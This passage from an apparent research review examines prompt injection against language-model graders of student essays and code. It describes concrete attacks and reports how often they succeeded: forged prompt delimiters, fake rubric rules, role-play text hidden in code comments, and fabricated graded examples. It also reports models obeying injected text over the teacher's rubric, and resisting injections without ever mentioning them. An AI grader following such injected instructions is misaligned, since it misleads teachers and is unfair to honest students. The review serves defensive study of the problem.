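The last column matters for repairs because ordinary programming can fix a script that records the judge's correct verdict wrongly, but changing the extraction code will not help if the judge itself awards full marks.

### When the script misreads the judge

The scoring script gave a high score to the submission that simply asked for full marks, although the judge, according to Chiang and colleagues, always recognised that it did not deserve one. In one published reply, the judge refused the request and gave the final score as "N/A", but it had also quoted the student's words, and the script recorded the 10 in that quotation.

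Taking the last score in the reply instead of the first would not have worked here, even though the verdict normally comes at the end. A script searching for the set phrase followed by a number would have skipped "N/A" and returned the quoted 10, the only score in the reply. A safer script would read the verdict from a separate field and, if the number was missing, record the grade as missing and refer the answer to a person.

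The script also had no rule for impossible scores. The student who got 94 had submitted a normal essay with references, then added a criterion saying that if the essay cited more than one reference, the judge should score it out of 87 and could go higher. The student ended by asking for 94 out of 87. In the published reply, the judge praises the essay at length under each of the real criteria, then gives it 94. The model should not have adopted the student's scale, and the script should have rejected a score more than nine times the maximum.

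Extraction can fail without any manipulation. About 51% of the Taiwan students had to run the judge again because its replies did not follow the required format and the script could not read a score. Requiring the judge to fill in fixed fields solves only part of this problem. Keuper had ten models review research papers using fixed fields, with ratings limited to 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. All ten returned the right fields, but four gave ratings that were not on the scale, most often 4, in more than half of their reviews. A script therefore has to check the value as well as the format.

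### When the judge follows the student

In the other three submissions, the judge itself accepted the student's instructions. One contained a single Korean word and a rule that any essay including that word should get full marks. The real criteria allowed only English. In one reply, the judge points out the conflict, calls the student's rule "your instruction", as if the teacher had written it, and awards 10. In another, it says it has received no essay and asks for one.

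The mistake is easier to understand given the judge's prompt, which had a list of criteria followed by an essay slot containing another criterion in much the same style. Ye and colleagues found that models identify the source of a text mainly by how it sounds, even when a tag gives a different source.

The submission with the second task made better use of this weakness and succeeded in all 20 gradings. The course had published the teacher's prompt, and the student began by copying its closing sentence, which made the essay section appear to have ended. The student then announced a new assignment of three simple equations, gave correct solutions, and added that the final score should be the higher of the two marks. The judge's published reply contains a guess that someone forgot to include the essay, a correct check of the algebra, and a score of 10 out of 10.

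Another student submitted a placeholder requesting an essay good enough to earn full marks. Sometimes the judge wrote the essay and graded that. Other times it responded that it could not write an essay for evaluation and gave no score, which counted as a 0. Homework 2 already let students use a language model to write the essay, but this student left the prompting to the grader as well. Chiang and colleagues had not seen this attack in earlier research and suggest that it may work only against graders, since a model judge can write an essay and has a full description of what a good one contains.

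These attacks succeeded even though the prompt already included a warning to ignore such changes. For homework 9, a summary of a recorded lecture, the teaching team strengthened the warning. They marked the start and end of the submission with a sentence before it and another after it, and told the judge to treat any new grading rules inside as off-topic. This stopped the five attacks from homework 2.

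The grading prompt placed each submission between an opening and a closing sentence. One student got around this by typing a copy of the closing sentence, so that the submission seemed to end early. The student then added a rule giving 100 points for any summary, an instruction to add this to the score from a second rule, and a copy of the opening sentence. This made the teacher's real criteria, which followed the submission, look like the second rule. The judge gave a perfect score to a summary that was just one sentence about loving generative AI. Hajizada and colleagues' markers are designed to prevent this kind of forgery.

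A model that followed instructions less readily would be harder to manipulate in this way, but it would also be a worse grader, because applying a rubric requires following instructions. In Keuper's test, most of the models that kept to the rating scale also followed the hidden instructions, while most of those that often broke the scale hardly responded to them. Keuper suspects that models are vulnerable because they can follow a prompt precisely.

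The Taiwan replies often included a remark that the essay was missing or that the instructions conflicted, so a person reading them would have known something was wrong. Newer models resist many hidden instructions, but Wanjura and colleagues found that even when these models resist an instruction, their replies almost never mention it.

### Trying again until it works

The attack with the Korean word scored an average of 3.6 out of 10 over 20 tries. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread, was 4.8. That is about as large as it can be for scores between 0 and 10 with this average, so nearly every try must have scored either 0, a complete failure, or 10, a complete success. A single try therefore succeeds about 36% of the time.

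That is enough for a student who can hand in the best of several replies. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With five tries at 36% each, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.64⁵, or about 89%. For the other two attacks whose scores varied, the same approximation gives success rates of 63% for the request that the judge write the essay and 85% for the request for full marks.

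| Attack | One try | Two tries | Five tries | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion met by a single word | 36% | 59% | 89% | 99% |
| Judge writes the essay | 63% | 86% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Request for full marks | 85% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Each grading cost between 5 and 9 cents, and the free allowance was 50 cents a day, so a student could try an attack five times in one day. A two-week assignment allowed about 80 tries, enough to give an attack that worked just under 1% of the time a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

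Twenty gradings give only a rough estimate of a success rate, so the true rate for the single-word attack could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 57%. At 18%, five tries would succeed at least once 63% of the time instead of 89%. With 80 tries, at least one success is practically certain even at 18%.

Chiang and colleagues suggest a smaller allowance to discourage students from regenerating replies. It would have to be very small, because the table shows that even two tries give the weakest of these attacks a better than even chance of working. A tight limit would also hurt honest students who need another try because the judge ignored the required format.

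Removing the randomness has a similar drawback. A model can be set to choose the most probable token at every step, which makes its replies to the same prompt nearly identical. The teaching team rejected this setting because a student whose essay produced an unreadable reply would get the same reply every time. The setting also would not have stopped a determined cheat, who could change a few words and try again.

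Averaging works better against unreliable attacks. For courses in which the teaching team runs the judge, Chiang and colleagues propose grading each submission several times and using the mean. With five gradings, the single-word attack would get full marks only if all five succeeded, a chance of 0.36⁵, or about 0.6%. The submission would still average 3.6 out of 10 for one Korean word and a made-up rule. Averaging doesn't help against the added maths task, which scored 10 every time. Students who can test their work on the same judge beforehand can look for an attack that reliable before they submit.

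## How often hidden instructions succeed on recent models

Two studies of models newer than the one the Taiwan students manipulated got fairly similar results where their tests overlap. Their overall figures aren't directly comparable, because they used different models, attacks and measures of success. In April 2026, Wanjura and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School reported that hidden instructions raised the scores from three leading model families by an average of only 2.6 percentage points. Two months later, Li and colleagues reported that injected text raised the score in 56.9% of cases.

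### Plain commands to large models

Wanjura and colleagues used 72 papers by university students and 72 research papers, which were much longer. The model judge gave each paper 0, 1 or 2 points on each of five criteria, such as structure and use of evidence, for a total out of 10. The researchers steered the scores towards the middle of the scale so that a manipulated score would have room to rise.

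They graded seven versions of each paper, one without an injection and six with one. The injection was either a single sentence or a long paragraph, placed at the beginning, middle or end of the paper. Both texts demanded full marks. The paragraph also claimed authority over all earlier instructions and told the judge not to mention it. Each judge graded every version ten times. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, did about 40,000 gradings. These models were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. They tested GPT-5.2 both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The older and smaller GPT-4o mini did about 10,000 more gradings.

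A rise of 2.6 percentage points is about a quarter of a point out of 10. With so many gradings it is statistically significant, but the researchers consider it negligible for most practical purposes. Claude Opus 4.5's scores barely changed with any version, and the effects on GPT-5.2 were small. But the long paragraph raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores for the research papers by more than 10 percentage points when it was placed at the beginning or in the middle, though it had no effect at the end. For a school that grades long dissertations with Gemini 3 Pro, that figure matters more than the pooled average.

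Wording also mattered. Across the frontier models, the paragraph had more than twice the effect of the single sentence. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), a study of AI peer review, found that the wording of injections made more difference than their position or number for Gemini 3 Flash. The strongest version almost completely controlled the outcome, while weaker ones had much smaller effects. Wanjura and colleagues tried only two texts and warn that more sophisticated attacks could do better.

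### Smaller and cheaper models

GPT-4o mini was far easier to manipulate. The injections raised its scores by an average of nearly two points out of 10. The injected paragraph was up to six times as effective as the injected sentence, and it worked best at the end of the paper, the only position where it had no effect on Gemini 3 Pro.

Four of the five graders that Li and colleagues tested are also small or inexpensive. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash are cheaper versions of their makers' main models, and Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B are small models that anyone can download. The fifth is Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers collected 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions. More than 20 came from college artificial intelligence classes, and the rest were school questions on essay writing, chemistry and earth science.

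The simplest attack used five fixed templates, each a sentence or two long. For example, one template claimed that the rubric had changed, and another replaced the question with a trivial one. The table averages the results over the four subjects.

| Grader | Attack success rate | Average score gain (% of the scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | −1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60% | 21 |
| GPT-5-mini | 77% | 23 |
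| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 61 |

The two studies mostly agree on plain commands. Both found that these commands hardly changed the scores a Claude model gave, but raised a small OpenAI model's scores by about a fifth of the scale. The average of 56.9% is high largely because Li and colleagues chose graders that are easy to manipulate. Their choice is realistic, though, since a school with thousands of answers to mark has good reason to pick a cheap model.

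Larger models are not always harder to fool. *GradingAttack* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models that marked answers as right or wrong. One attack told the grader that it was in a role-playing game and had to pretend the answer was correct. Depending on the set of questions, this attack succeeded in 0.3% to 8% of cases on Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and in 53% to 81% on the version that had. On a version twice as large, also trained to follow instructions, it succeeded in at least 98% of cases. Li and colleagues suggest that commercial models do better because many of their makers train them specifically against injections. Without such training, a larger model may just be better at following the student's instructions.

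### Fabricated grading examples

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much weaker against an attack that contains no command. Li and colleagues put 32 fabricated grading examples in front of the student's answer. Each contained a question, an answer, and a full mark with an explanation praising the answer, even when the answer was blank. Grading prompts often include a few marked answers to show the judge how strict to be, and the fabricated examples exploit this practice to make the judge more lenient.

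On average, this attack raised the score Claude gave for 47% of answers, with a gain of 14% of the scale. The success rate was lowest in chemistry, at 20%, and highest for essays, at 72%. By contrast, text that a second language model had refined over several rounds against Gemini 3 Flash succeeded against Claude at most 4% of the time, possibly because it was tailored to a different grader.

Wanjura and colleagues did not test fabricated examples, so their results for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 show resistance only to direct commands. Neither study shows whether 32 examples would also have worked on those larger models.

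A modest word limit would stop this attack, because thirty-two examples take up far more space than a short answer. But where students upload whole documents, they could hide the examples in the file as they would any other text. They could also prepare the examples well before an exam, because the examples do not have to be about the question.

The length of the honest work may matter too. A one-sentence command can make up much of a short answer, while even a long paragraph is a small part of a research paper. This may help explain why Li and colleagues found larger effects. But Gemini 3 Pro was most vulnerable on the longer papers, so long submissions are not always safer. Neither study varied length alone.

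### What counts as a success

The two headline figures also measure different things, since 2.6 points is the average gain and 56.9% is the share of answers whose score rose at all. Both could come from the same results. Suppose a judge grades 100 papers on a 10-point scale, then regrades them with hidden instructions added. If 57 scores rise by one point, 31 fall by one point and 12 stay the same, the attack success rate is 57%, but the average gain is 0.26 points, or 2.6 percentage points.

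In this invented case, most of the change in score could be random, like the change when an unstable judge regrades the same work. When Hajizada and colleagues graded work repeatedly with GPT-5-mini, one student's totals differed by 6.5 points. Those totals covered 26 questions, so the mark for a single question would vary less.

Li and colleagues graded each answer five times to reduce the effect of chance, but some probably remains. On the questions about artificial intelligence, the machine-refined text counted as a success against GPT-5-mini for 29% of answers. The average gain was only 3% of the scale, which was not statistically significant, so many scores must have fallen. Chance cannot explain the main results, however. Random variation would not give Llama-3.1-8B an average gain of 61% of the scale. Random rises also seem to be uncommon for Claude, since neither the templates nor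 the machine-refined text had a success rate above 9% in any subject, and the average gains were close to zero or negative.

Other researchers separate the effect of an attack from ordinary variation. *LongPIBench* (2026) reports how often a model does what the attacker wants when there is no injection. One model that reviewed papers did so 3% of the time without an attack and 100% of the time with one. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the model does not make the same error without it. A grading study could do the same by regrading a second set of unaltered answers and subtracting the share of scores that rise.

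Even with the effect of chance removed, a success rate is a poor guide to how many marks a student gains. Gemini 3 Flash gave higher scores to 84% of the manipulated answers on artificial intelligence and 87% of those on earth science, but the average gains were 20% and 76% of the scale, respectively.

*When AI Is Fooled* uses a stricter definition of success, under which the mark has to reach a target. In the study, six chatbots, in the versions available in August 2025, marked 32 real exam answers from a business course at Hong Kong Baptist University out of 12. The hidden text asked for either a pass, which required 4 points, or a mark in the top category, which began at 9. When the chatbots received one answer at a time, every attack reached its target on all six.

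The texts that asked for a pass raised marks by an average of 1.4 to 2.3 points, depending on the chatbot, and those that asked for a top mark raised them by 3.8 to 5.6. The smaller rise was enough to turn a fail into a pass every time, so the rate of false certification was 100%. A student who asks only for a pass may also attract less attention than one who asks for full marks. In one example, Copilot raised an answer's mark from 3 points to exactly 4 or exactly 9, depending on the request.

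These results come from a single exam question and about 500 gradings across six chatbots, two ways of grading and several starting marks. The chatbots included Gemini 2.5 Flash and ChatGPT with GPT-4o, and newer models have since replaced both. The researchers had also tuned their text on chatbots beforehand. The study is good evidence that consumer chatbots of 2025 were easy to manipulate, but much weaker evidence about graders that use current models.

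*GradingAttack* is harder to interpret. Its role-play text had average success rates of 38% to 49% across five sets of questions. A second attack, which added 20 tokens chosen by an algorithm over up to 500 rounds, succeeded in 15% to 28% of cases. The algorithm needs access to the grading model's internals, which a student would not normally have.

Li and colleagues object that *GradingAttack* measures success by how much accuracy the grader loses, while students want higher marks. The objection applies best to *GradingAttack*'s "camouflage" score, which is designed to reward attacks that change verdicts without changing the grader's overall accuracy. The score multiplies the square root of the success rate by a weight that depends on accuracy after the attack divided by accuracy before it. An attack that keeps 99% of the original accuracy gets about five times the weight of one that keeps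 half. An attack can therefore score well by getting some wrong answers marked right and a similar number of right answers marked wrong, even though the second kind of error doesn't help any student.

The objection applies less to the paper's other figures. The success rate counts how often the grader gives the verdict the attacker wanted, but the paper separately reports how many wrong answers the grader came to accept. The role-play text got more than 35% of wrong answers accepted on maths problems from China's college entrance examination. However, most of the answers in the study came from 42 language models playing the part of students.

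### The same model in different graders

A model that resists injections in one grader may follow them in another, and GPT-4.1 is the clearest example. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) used it to mark trial exam essays by ninth-grade pupils in Estonia. They added a one-sentence demand for the maximum score to the end of each of 100 essays. The average mark rose by 6.43 points out of 27. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and one gained 16.

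The Estonian grader marked the essay on each of nine criteria in a separate request, so that one judgement could not influence another. This gave no protection against the injection, because every request contained the whole essay, including the injected sentence.

Hajizada and colleagues tested the same model, GPT-4.1, in their notebook grader, which cleans the student's text and marks where it begins and ends. They wrote weak answers to three questions and added six kinds of injection to each, including a direct override, a false message that grading was complete and a self-assessment that echoed the rubric. None of the six raised the marks on any question. The comparison suggests that the defences helped, but it can't isolate their effect, because the two graders also differed in language, subject and rubric, and this study altered only three answers while the other altered 100 essays.

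The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was less reliable with the same defences. On one question, all six injections raised the mark, by an average of 1 point out of 10. The other two questions showed no gain, and on one of them the average mark fell by 0.83 out of 8. The researchers explain that some injections drew the judge's attention to weaknesses in the answer. Trying an injection can therefore lower a student's mark, although these losses were small.

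Success also depends on where the injected text appears in the full prompt. On the Chinese entrance-exam problems, the role-play text in *GradingAttack* succeeded 49% of the time when it came after the whole grading prompt, 30% when it came directly after the student's answer, and 15% when it came directly before the answer. Students usually control only the answer, so the two lower figures are a better guide to what they could achieve.

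Teachers may also weaken an attack unintentionally by uploading the whole class's work at once. When work was marked this way in *When AI Is Fooled*, the texts that asked for a top mark reached their target in only 9% to 63% of cases, depending on the chatbot, and the average gain fell to between 0.4 and 2 points. These figures suggest that batch marking reduces the distortion, although the paper concludes that it makes the distortion worse. But batch marking also made the chatbots more lenient with everyone, and four of the six failed no one even without an attack. The chatbots also repeated some of their explanations from one student to the next.

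### Silent resistance

A judge that ignores a hidden instruction seldom reports it. The frontier models that Wanjura and colleagues tested mentioned an injection in only 1.4% of trials. Claude Opus 4.5, which resisted injections best, mentioned them in 0.1%. GPT-5.2 without reasoning and Gemini 3 Pro mentioned them in 2.6% to 2.8%, and GPT-4o mini never did.

The models mentioned the single sentence in 2.3% of trials and the long paragraph in 0.6%. The paragraph included an instruction not to mention it, which some models may have followed while ignoring the demand for full marks. Position made a larger difference. The models mentioned 4.1% of the injections in the middle of a paper but only 0.1% of those at the beginning or end.

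A teacher who uses a resistant model will therefore see normal marks and comments, and will not learn that a student tried to cheat. The teacher also cannot judge from the lack of warnings how common such attempts are. Wanjura and colleagues advise important users of AI grading to have a second model check the transcripts.

A successful attack can be easier to spot than a failed one. Li and colleagues noticed that judges often attributed a raised score to an updated instruction. In *When AI Is Fooled*, the explanation sometimes contradicted the mark. DeepSeek gave one failing answer the 9 points requested in its hidden text, but described the analysis as "critically underdeveloped" and noted frequent language errors. That comment would give a teacher reason to doubt the mark. But Copilot's explanations usually matched its inflated marks, so reading the comments would not always help.

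### Models released since mid-2026

The newest model in any of these tests on student prose is Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the first half of 2026. Later studies have used newer models as graders, but they mainly measure accuracy. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models marked a computer science exam with no more error than human graders. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) had models including Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6 grade data science projects written by other models. The researchers planted seven faults, one at a time, in a project that had scored well. Only the use of simulated data lowered its score substantially, which suggests that better models can still overlook serious faults even when nobody is trying to manipulate them.

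Evidence on how newer models handle hidden instructions comes mostly from tasks other than grading. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (November 2026) tested instructions hidden in technical documents from which a model had to produce compliance paperwork. Attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in 10.7% of cases on average, against the older GPT-4o in 55.8%, and against three small open models in 84% to 90%. Direct attempts to override Claude's instructions never worked, so the successful attacks on it must have been of other kinds. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which withstood plain commands but not fabricated examples.

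Small judge models are still vulnerable. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (November 2026) tested models designed to give quick verdicts in place of a general language model. For one of these models, Kev-4B, a note addressed to the evaluator reversed 24% to 33% of the correct verdicts.

Newer models are not always safer. *INFUSE* (2026) tested agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools, and found that injections compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of attempts and the newer GPT-5.4 in 12.6%. The much smaller GPT-5-Nano had the lowest rate, at 8.4%. A small agent may fail to carry out an attacker's instructions because they are too difficult for it, but a grader needs little ability to write down a higher number. Schools therefore cannot assume that these models would rank in the same order when used as graders.

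## Comments and names in submitted code

In programming assignments, students can inject text addressed to the model judge in places that essays lack, such as comments that explain a step, or names like "total" and "average" for the values a program stores. The injected text doesn't change how the program runs.

### What the compiler discards

*The Compliance Paradox* (Sahoo et al., January 2026) compares what a compiler and a language model each extract from the same file. The compiler converts the source code into a syntax tree, which represents the program's operations and how they fit together. The tree leaves out comments and spacing and keeps names only as labels, while the model receives all of them along with the code.

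The researchers define the attack surface as the difference between the two:

S = V_model(x) \ V_compiler(x)

Here x is the program, each V is the set of information that the model or the compiler extracts from it, and the backslash means "everything in the first set that is not in the second". A manipulation φ is valid if it stays within S, the altered program still compiles, and the program gives the same output as before for every input i:

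Exec(x ⊕ φ, i) = Exec(x, i)

The student wants the valid change φ with the highest expected score. The altered program behaves exactly like the original, so it deserves the same marks for correctness, and a judge that consistently gives it higher marks is grading incorrectly.

Students can put the text in three places. The simplest is a comment or the description at the top of a Python function. They can also rename variables and functions so that the names spell out a message, or put the message in code that never runs, such as a branch whose condition is always false. Unreachable code fits the formal definition less neatly because the compiler includes it in the syntax tree, but it doesn't change the program's behaviour. A grader that deletes comments before calling the judge removes only the first kind of message.

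Two studies of older models confirm that comments and names affect how models interpret code, even when they contain no instructions. In *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 17 models predicted the output of short programs without reasoning step by step. Adding comments that contradicted the code lowered accuracy by an average of 13.5 percentage points. Replacing names with generic ones lowered it by 8.2 points on human-written programs, but by only 2.4 on machine-generated programs, whose function names were already generic. Three models built for step-by-step reasoning were less affected by most of the changes, but used two to three times as many tokens.

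Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, asked models whether programs were correct. GPT-4o wrongly accepted 37% of the faulty Python programs. It accepted 45% when the researchers replaced the variable names with random 24-letter strings, and 49% when they instead added a two-word comment declaring the code correct. A student could easily write that comment without ever having heard of prompt injection.

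Sahoo and colleagues tested more deliberate attacks, which they group into five classes:

| Class | What the injected text does | Main hiding place |
|---|---|---|
| Altered surface | Puts the request into emoji, a simple cipher or a less common language | Names |
| Disguised request | Presents the request as part of something harmless, or splits it into fragments | Comments |
| Changed role | Tells the judge to act as someone or something other than a strict grader | Comments |
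| Persuasion | Offers invented evidence, appeals to fairness or tries to build a relationship | Comments |
| Constrained output | Supplies a reply format or sample gradings that lead to a high score | Code that never runs |

### Decoupling probability and severity

The January study calls its attack success rate the "decoupling probability" because a successful attack produces a score that no longer reflects the code. The threshold for success is 15% of the total marks.

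The severity index measures how much harm the rises do. For one submission marked out of 100, with a pass mark of 50, it is

severity = min(100, (score after − score before) × (1 + 2c))

where c is 1 if the score moves from below 50 to 50 or above, and 0 otherwise. A rise that turns a fail into a pass therefore counts three times as much as any other, up to a maximum of 100. The index for a batch is the average over all its submissions. An invented batch of five shows how the measures differ:

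| Submission | Score before | Score after | Rise | Counts as decoupled | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 90 | 70 | yes | 100 (capped from 210) |
| B | 35 | 48 | 13 | no | 13 |
| C | 42 | 54 | 12 | no | 36 |
| D | 60 | 85 | 25 | yes | 25 |
| E | 70 | 60 | −10 | no | −10 |

Two of the five submissions count as decoupled, so the decoupling probability is 40%. The average score gain is 22 marks, and the severity index is 32.8 (164 ÷ 5).

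Submission C is a false certification, but the decoupling probability does not count it because its score rose by less than the threshold. The severity index includes it, but the batch average of 32.8 does not show how many failing programs passed. The researchers interpret averages above 48 as a sign that models frequently gave full marks to code that does not compile. An average of 48 would also result if every program's score rose from 51 to 99, with no fail becoming a pass.

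The decoupling probability also depends on the programs in the sample. A program that scores 85 or more before the attack cannot gain more than 15 marks, so a sample of weak programs allows a higher probability than a sample of good ones.

### The same demand in different settings

Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues (2025) used a slightly different measure in their earlier study, *How to Trick Your AI TA*. They collected about 25,000 incorrect student programs from four academic sources and tested six models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and small open models from the Gemma and Llama families. The judge marked each program out of 100, with 60 marks for correctness, 30 for efficient use of time and memory, and 10 for format.

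The table shows eight of the 17 attacks they report, averaged over the six models:

| Injected text | Attack success rate | Average score change |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for full marks | 25% | +0.6 |
| Demand presented as part of a research study | 47% | +18.6 |
| Role play as a generous teacher | 88% | +50.9 |
| Role play with step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 0.0 |
| Persuasion by building a relationship | 35% | +5.8 |
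| Persuasion by asking for small concessions first | 35% | +3.1 |
| Persuasion by appeal to norms | 26% | +0.1 |
| Persuasion by invented evidence | 12% | −12.2 |

Role play was by far the strongest attack. It worked on every model, with success rates from 58% on the small Gemma model to 98% on GPT-4.1 mini. In the published examples, the texts for the first three rows make nearly the same demand in nearly the same words, so most of the difference in success must come from the setting. A demand that failed on its own often worked on the same judge when the text gave the judge a character to play. The research-study version was much less dependable than role play, succeeding 97% of the time on GPT-4.1 mini but only 13% on Llama 3.2.

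However, a role is not enough by itself, since the version that combined a role with step-by-step reasoning had almost no effect on the average score. Going through the code in steps may have drawn the judge's attention to its faults, but the study did not test this.

Persuasion did much worse than role play. Its success rates of 12% to 35% probably overstate its effect, because the study compared each score with the mark the program deserved under the rubric, not with the same judge's score for the unaltered program. If a judge would have scored a program too high anyway, the attack would still appear to have worked. The small average changes suggest that this happened, since many other scores must have been below the reference marks.

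Comparisons between attacks on the same judge are more reliable, because any general leniency affects all of them. In these comparisons, invented evidence was the weakest attack, with an average score below the reference mark on all six models. A claim that the program has passed its tests may lead the judge to look for errors, and these programs contained many.

The success rates also come from fewer programs than the size of the collection suggests. Nearly all of the published percentages are multiples of 1/122, which implies that the researchers tested each combination of model and attack on about 122 submissions. A rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Role play leads by much more than that, but the order of the weaker attacks is uncertain. At least one of the averages is also wrong. The text gives Llama 3.1 an average success rate of 65.8%, but its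 17 individual rates average 40.4%.

### Results by model and language

The January study corrected the main weakness of the earlier one by comparing each score with the same judge's score for the original program. People also checked 500 of the original scores, which had a correlation of 0.92 with their own assessments. The researchers created 25,000 altered submissions in Python, C, C++ and Java, but had the larger models score only 650 of them and the lighter models only 2,500.

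Role play was again the strongest attack. The table gives its decoupling probability for Python, for C++ and on average across all four languages. The next column averages all the attacks, which shows whether a model is vulnerable to attacks in general or only to role play.

| Model | Python | C++ | Four languages | All attacks | Severity of role play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5% | 100% | 95.8% | 36.4% | 51.0 |
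| Qwen3-235B | 88.7% | 94.6% | 89.0% | 24.1% | 30.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.6% | 33.3% | 32.4% | 24.4% | 1.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.4% | 97.8% | 92.2% | 43.5% | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.9% | 97.8% | 97.1% | 39.4% | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2% | 80.7% | 77.7% | 38.8% | 31.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.8% | 96.7% | 83.6% | 60.0% | 42.9 |
| GPT-5 | 62.1% | 91.0% | 71.6% | – | 28.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 23.0% | 33.3% | 29.5% | 25.4% | 0.6 |

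GPT-5 has no figure for all attacks because the researchers apparently tested only role play on it. Its role-play result can be compared with those of the other models, but it does not show how GPT-5 handles persuasion or disguised requests.

The attack worked on GPT-5 much more often with C++ than with Python. Sahoo and colleagues call this a "C++ blind spot" and think the language's long comments and headers bury the faulty logic under injected text. Their own results for other languages make this explanation doubtful. Java and C have the same style of block comment as C++, yet the attack's success rate on GPT-5 was 60.1% for Java, slightly lower than for Python, and 73.2% for C. The pattern also didn't hold for Gemma and both Llama models, on which the attack worked slightly more often with Python than with C++.

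The programs themselves could explain the gap instead. They came from several collections, and if the C++ programs were weaker to begin with, more of them had room to rise by over 15 marks. Moon and colleagues compared languages using problems from the same beginners' contest and found almost no difference. Superficial changes shifted accuracy by an average of 7.4 percentage points in C++ and 8.0 in Python. Their study used older models and milder changes, so GPT-5 could still have its own weakness with C++, but a school has little reason to treat C++ courses as a special risk.

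The low figures for GPT-5 Mini call for caution for a different reason. If 29.5% of its scores rose by more than 15 marks, those rises alone would add at least 4.4 to the severity index. The index was only 0.6, so by the published formula the remaining scores must have fallen by more than 5 marks on average. This could happen if the attack sometimes lowers scores, or if the model's scores vary when it grades the same work again.

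There is good reason to suspect such variation. The study reports a temperature of zero for every model, a setting that controls the randomness of the output, but Hajizada and colleagues report that the GPT-5 models they used do not accept a setting below 1. The January study also graded each submission only once, so some of GPT-5 Mini's 29.5% may be noise that exceeded the 15-mark threshold.

### Are more capable models easier to fool?

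Sahoo and colleagues argue from the January results that training a model to be helpful teaches it to obey whatever instructions it receives, including a student's, so the models that follow instructions best are the least reliable judges. They call this the compliance paradox and describe it as an inverse scaling law, in which robustness falls as capability rises.

Their table does not support the claim that larger models fail more often. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest models, had the highest failure rate, at 97.1%. GPT-OSS-120B is fifteen times as large and failed 32.4% of the time. Among the six open models, the rank correlation between size and failure under role play is about 0.09, or practically no relationship. Across all attacks, the three large open models failed on average 24% to 36% of the time and the three small ones 39% to 44%, the opposite of what the claim predicts.

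To explain the exceptions, the researchers suggest that GPT-5 Mini resisted because it could not follow complex instructions, and that GPT-OSS-120B had less intensive training in following them. But they also say that small open models failed because of their limited capacity. They therefore use limited ability to explain both why one small model resisted and why others did not, and an explanation this flexible would fit almost any result. The study did not separately measure how well the models follow instructions, so it cannot test this explanation.

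Other studies of code differ on whether larger models are more resistant to misleading comments. Moon and colleagues found that comments misdescribing the task harmed GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B more than the smaller models in the same families. Within the Llama family, however, a comment declaring the code correct had a larger effect on the 8B model than on the 70B. Lam and colleagues concluded that larger and newer models were generally more robust. On one of their two sets of programs, contradictory comments lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points for GPT-4o and 19 for GPT-4o mini. The trend had exceptions, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, which lost more accuracy than the older Gemini 1.5 Flash.

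The best evidence for the researchers' idea comes from *GradingAttack*, which compares two versions of a small model, both the same size. Role play worked far more often on the version trained to follow instructions than on the one without that training. This supports the narrower claim that learning to follow instructions creates the weakness. It does not show that each further gain in capability makes the weakness worse, since developers can also train models against injections.

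An experiment in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* provides similar evidence without any cheating. Researchers added three sentences to the instructor's own prompt, telling the grader to be harsh and never give partial credit to code that does not run. On a programming exam, 14 of 17 open models then gave marks too inaccurate to use, and three practically stopped awarding marks. The models ranged from 7 to 480 billion parameters, and size did not correlate significantly with how much their grading worsened. The main models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic became stricter but remained usable.

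A school therefore can't infer how well a model resists manipulation from its size, its coding skill or its response to a single kind of attack. GPT-5 Mini was the most resistant model in the January study, but plain commands raised its scores for most of the prose answers that Li and colleagues tested. They counted any increase, however small. All nine models in the January study date from 2025 or earlier, so their ranking is of limited use for choosing a grader now.

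### Grading without running the code

Neither study by Sahoo and colleagues ran the submitted programs against tests as part of grading. The January study mentions a compilation check for validating scores, but its judges awarded every mark by reading the code, including the 60 marks for correctness, which a conventional autograder would base largely on tests. The results therefore don't show how a pipeline that combines a model judge with tests would fare.

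Asking the judge to write tests is a poor substitute for running them. When Moon and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to write test cases before giving its verdict, the average effect of their changes on faulty programs fell from 8.4 to 4.1 percentage points. But the model's accuracy on unaltered correct programs also fell, from 79.7% to 63.8%. The model had to work out in its reply what each test would produce, and a comment can influence that reasoning too.

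A manipulation that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged cannot change the results of real tests. If tests decided all 60 marks for correctness under this rubric, injected text could affect only the other 40. Sahoo and colleagues recommend flagging submissions on which the tests and the judge strongly disagree, but they did not try this.

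## Persuasion without commands

A student can also try to raise a score by arguing that the work is good. Schools find this harder to forbid than a hidden command, because students have always tried to present their work well.

### A course that asked students to persuade the judge

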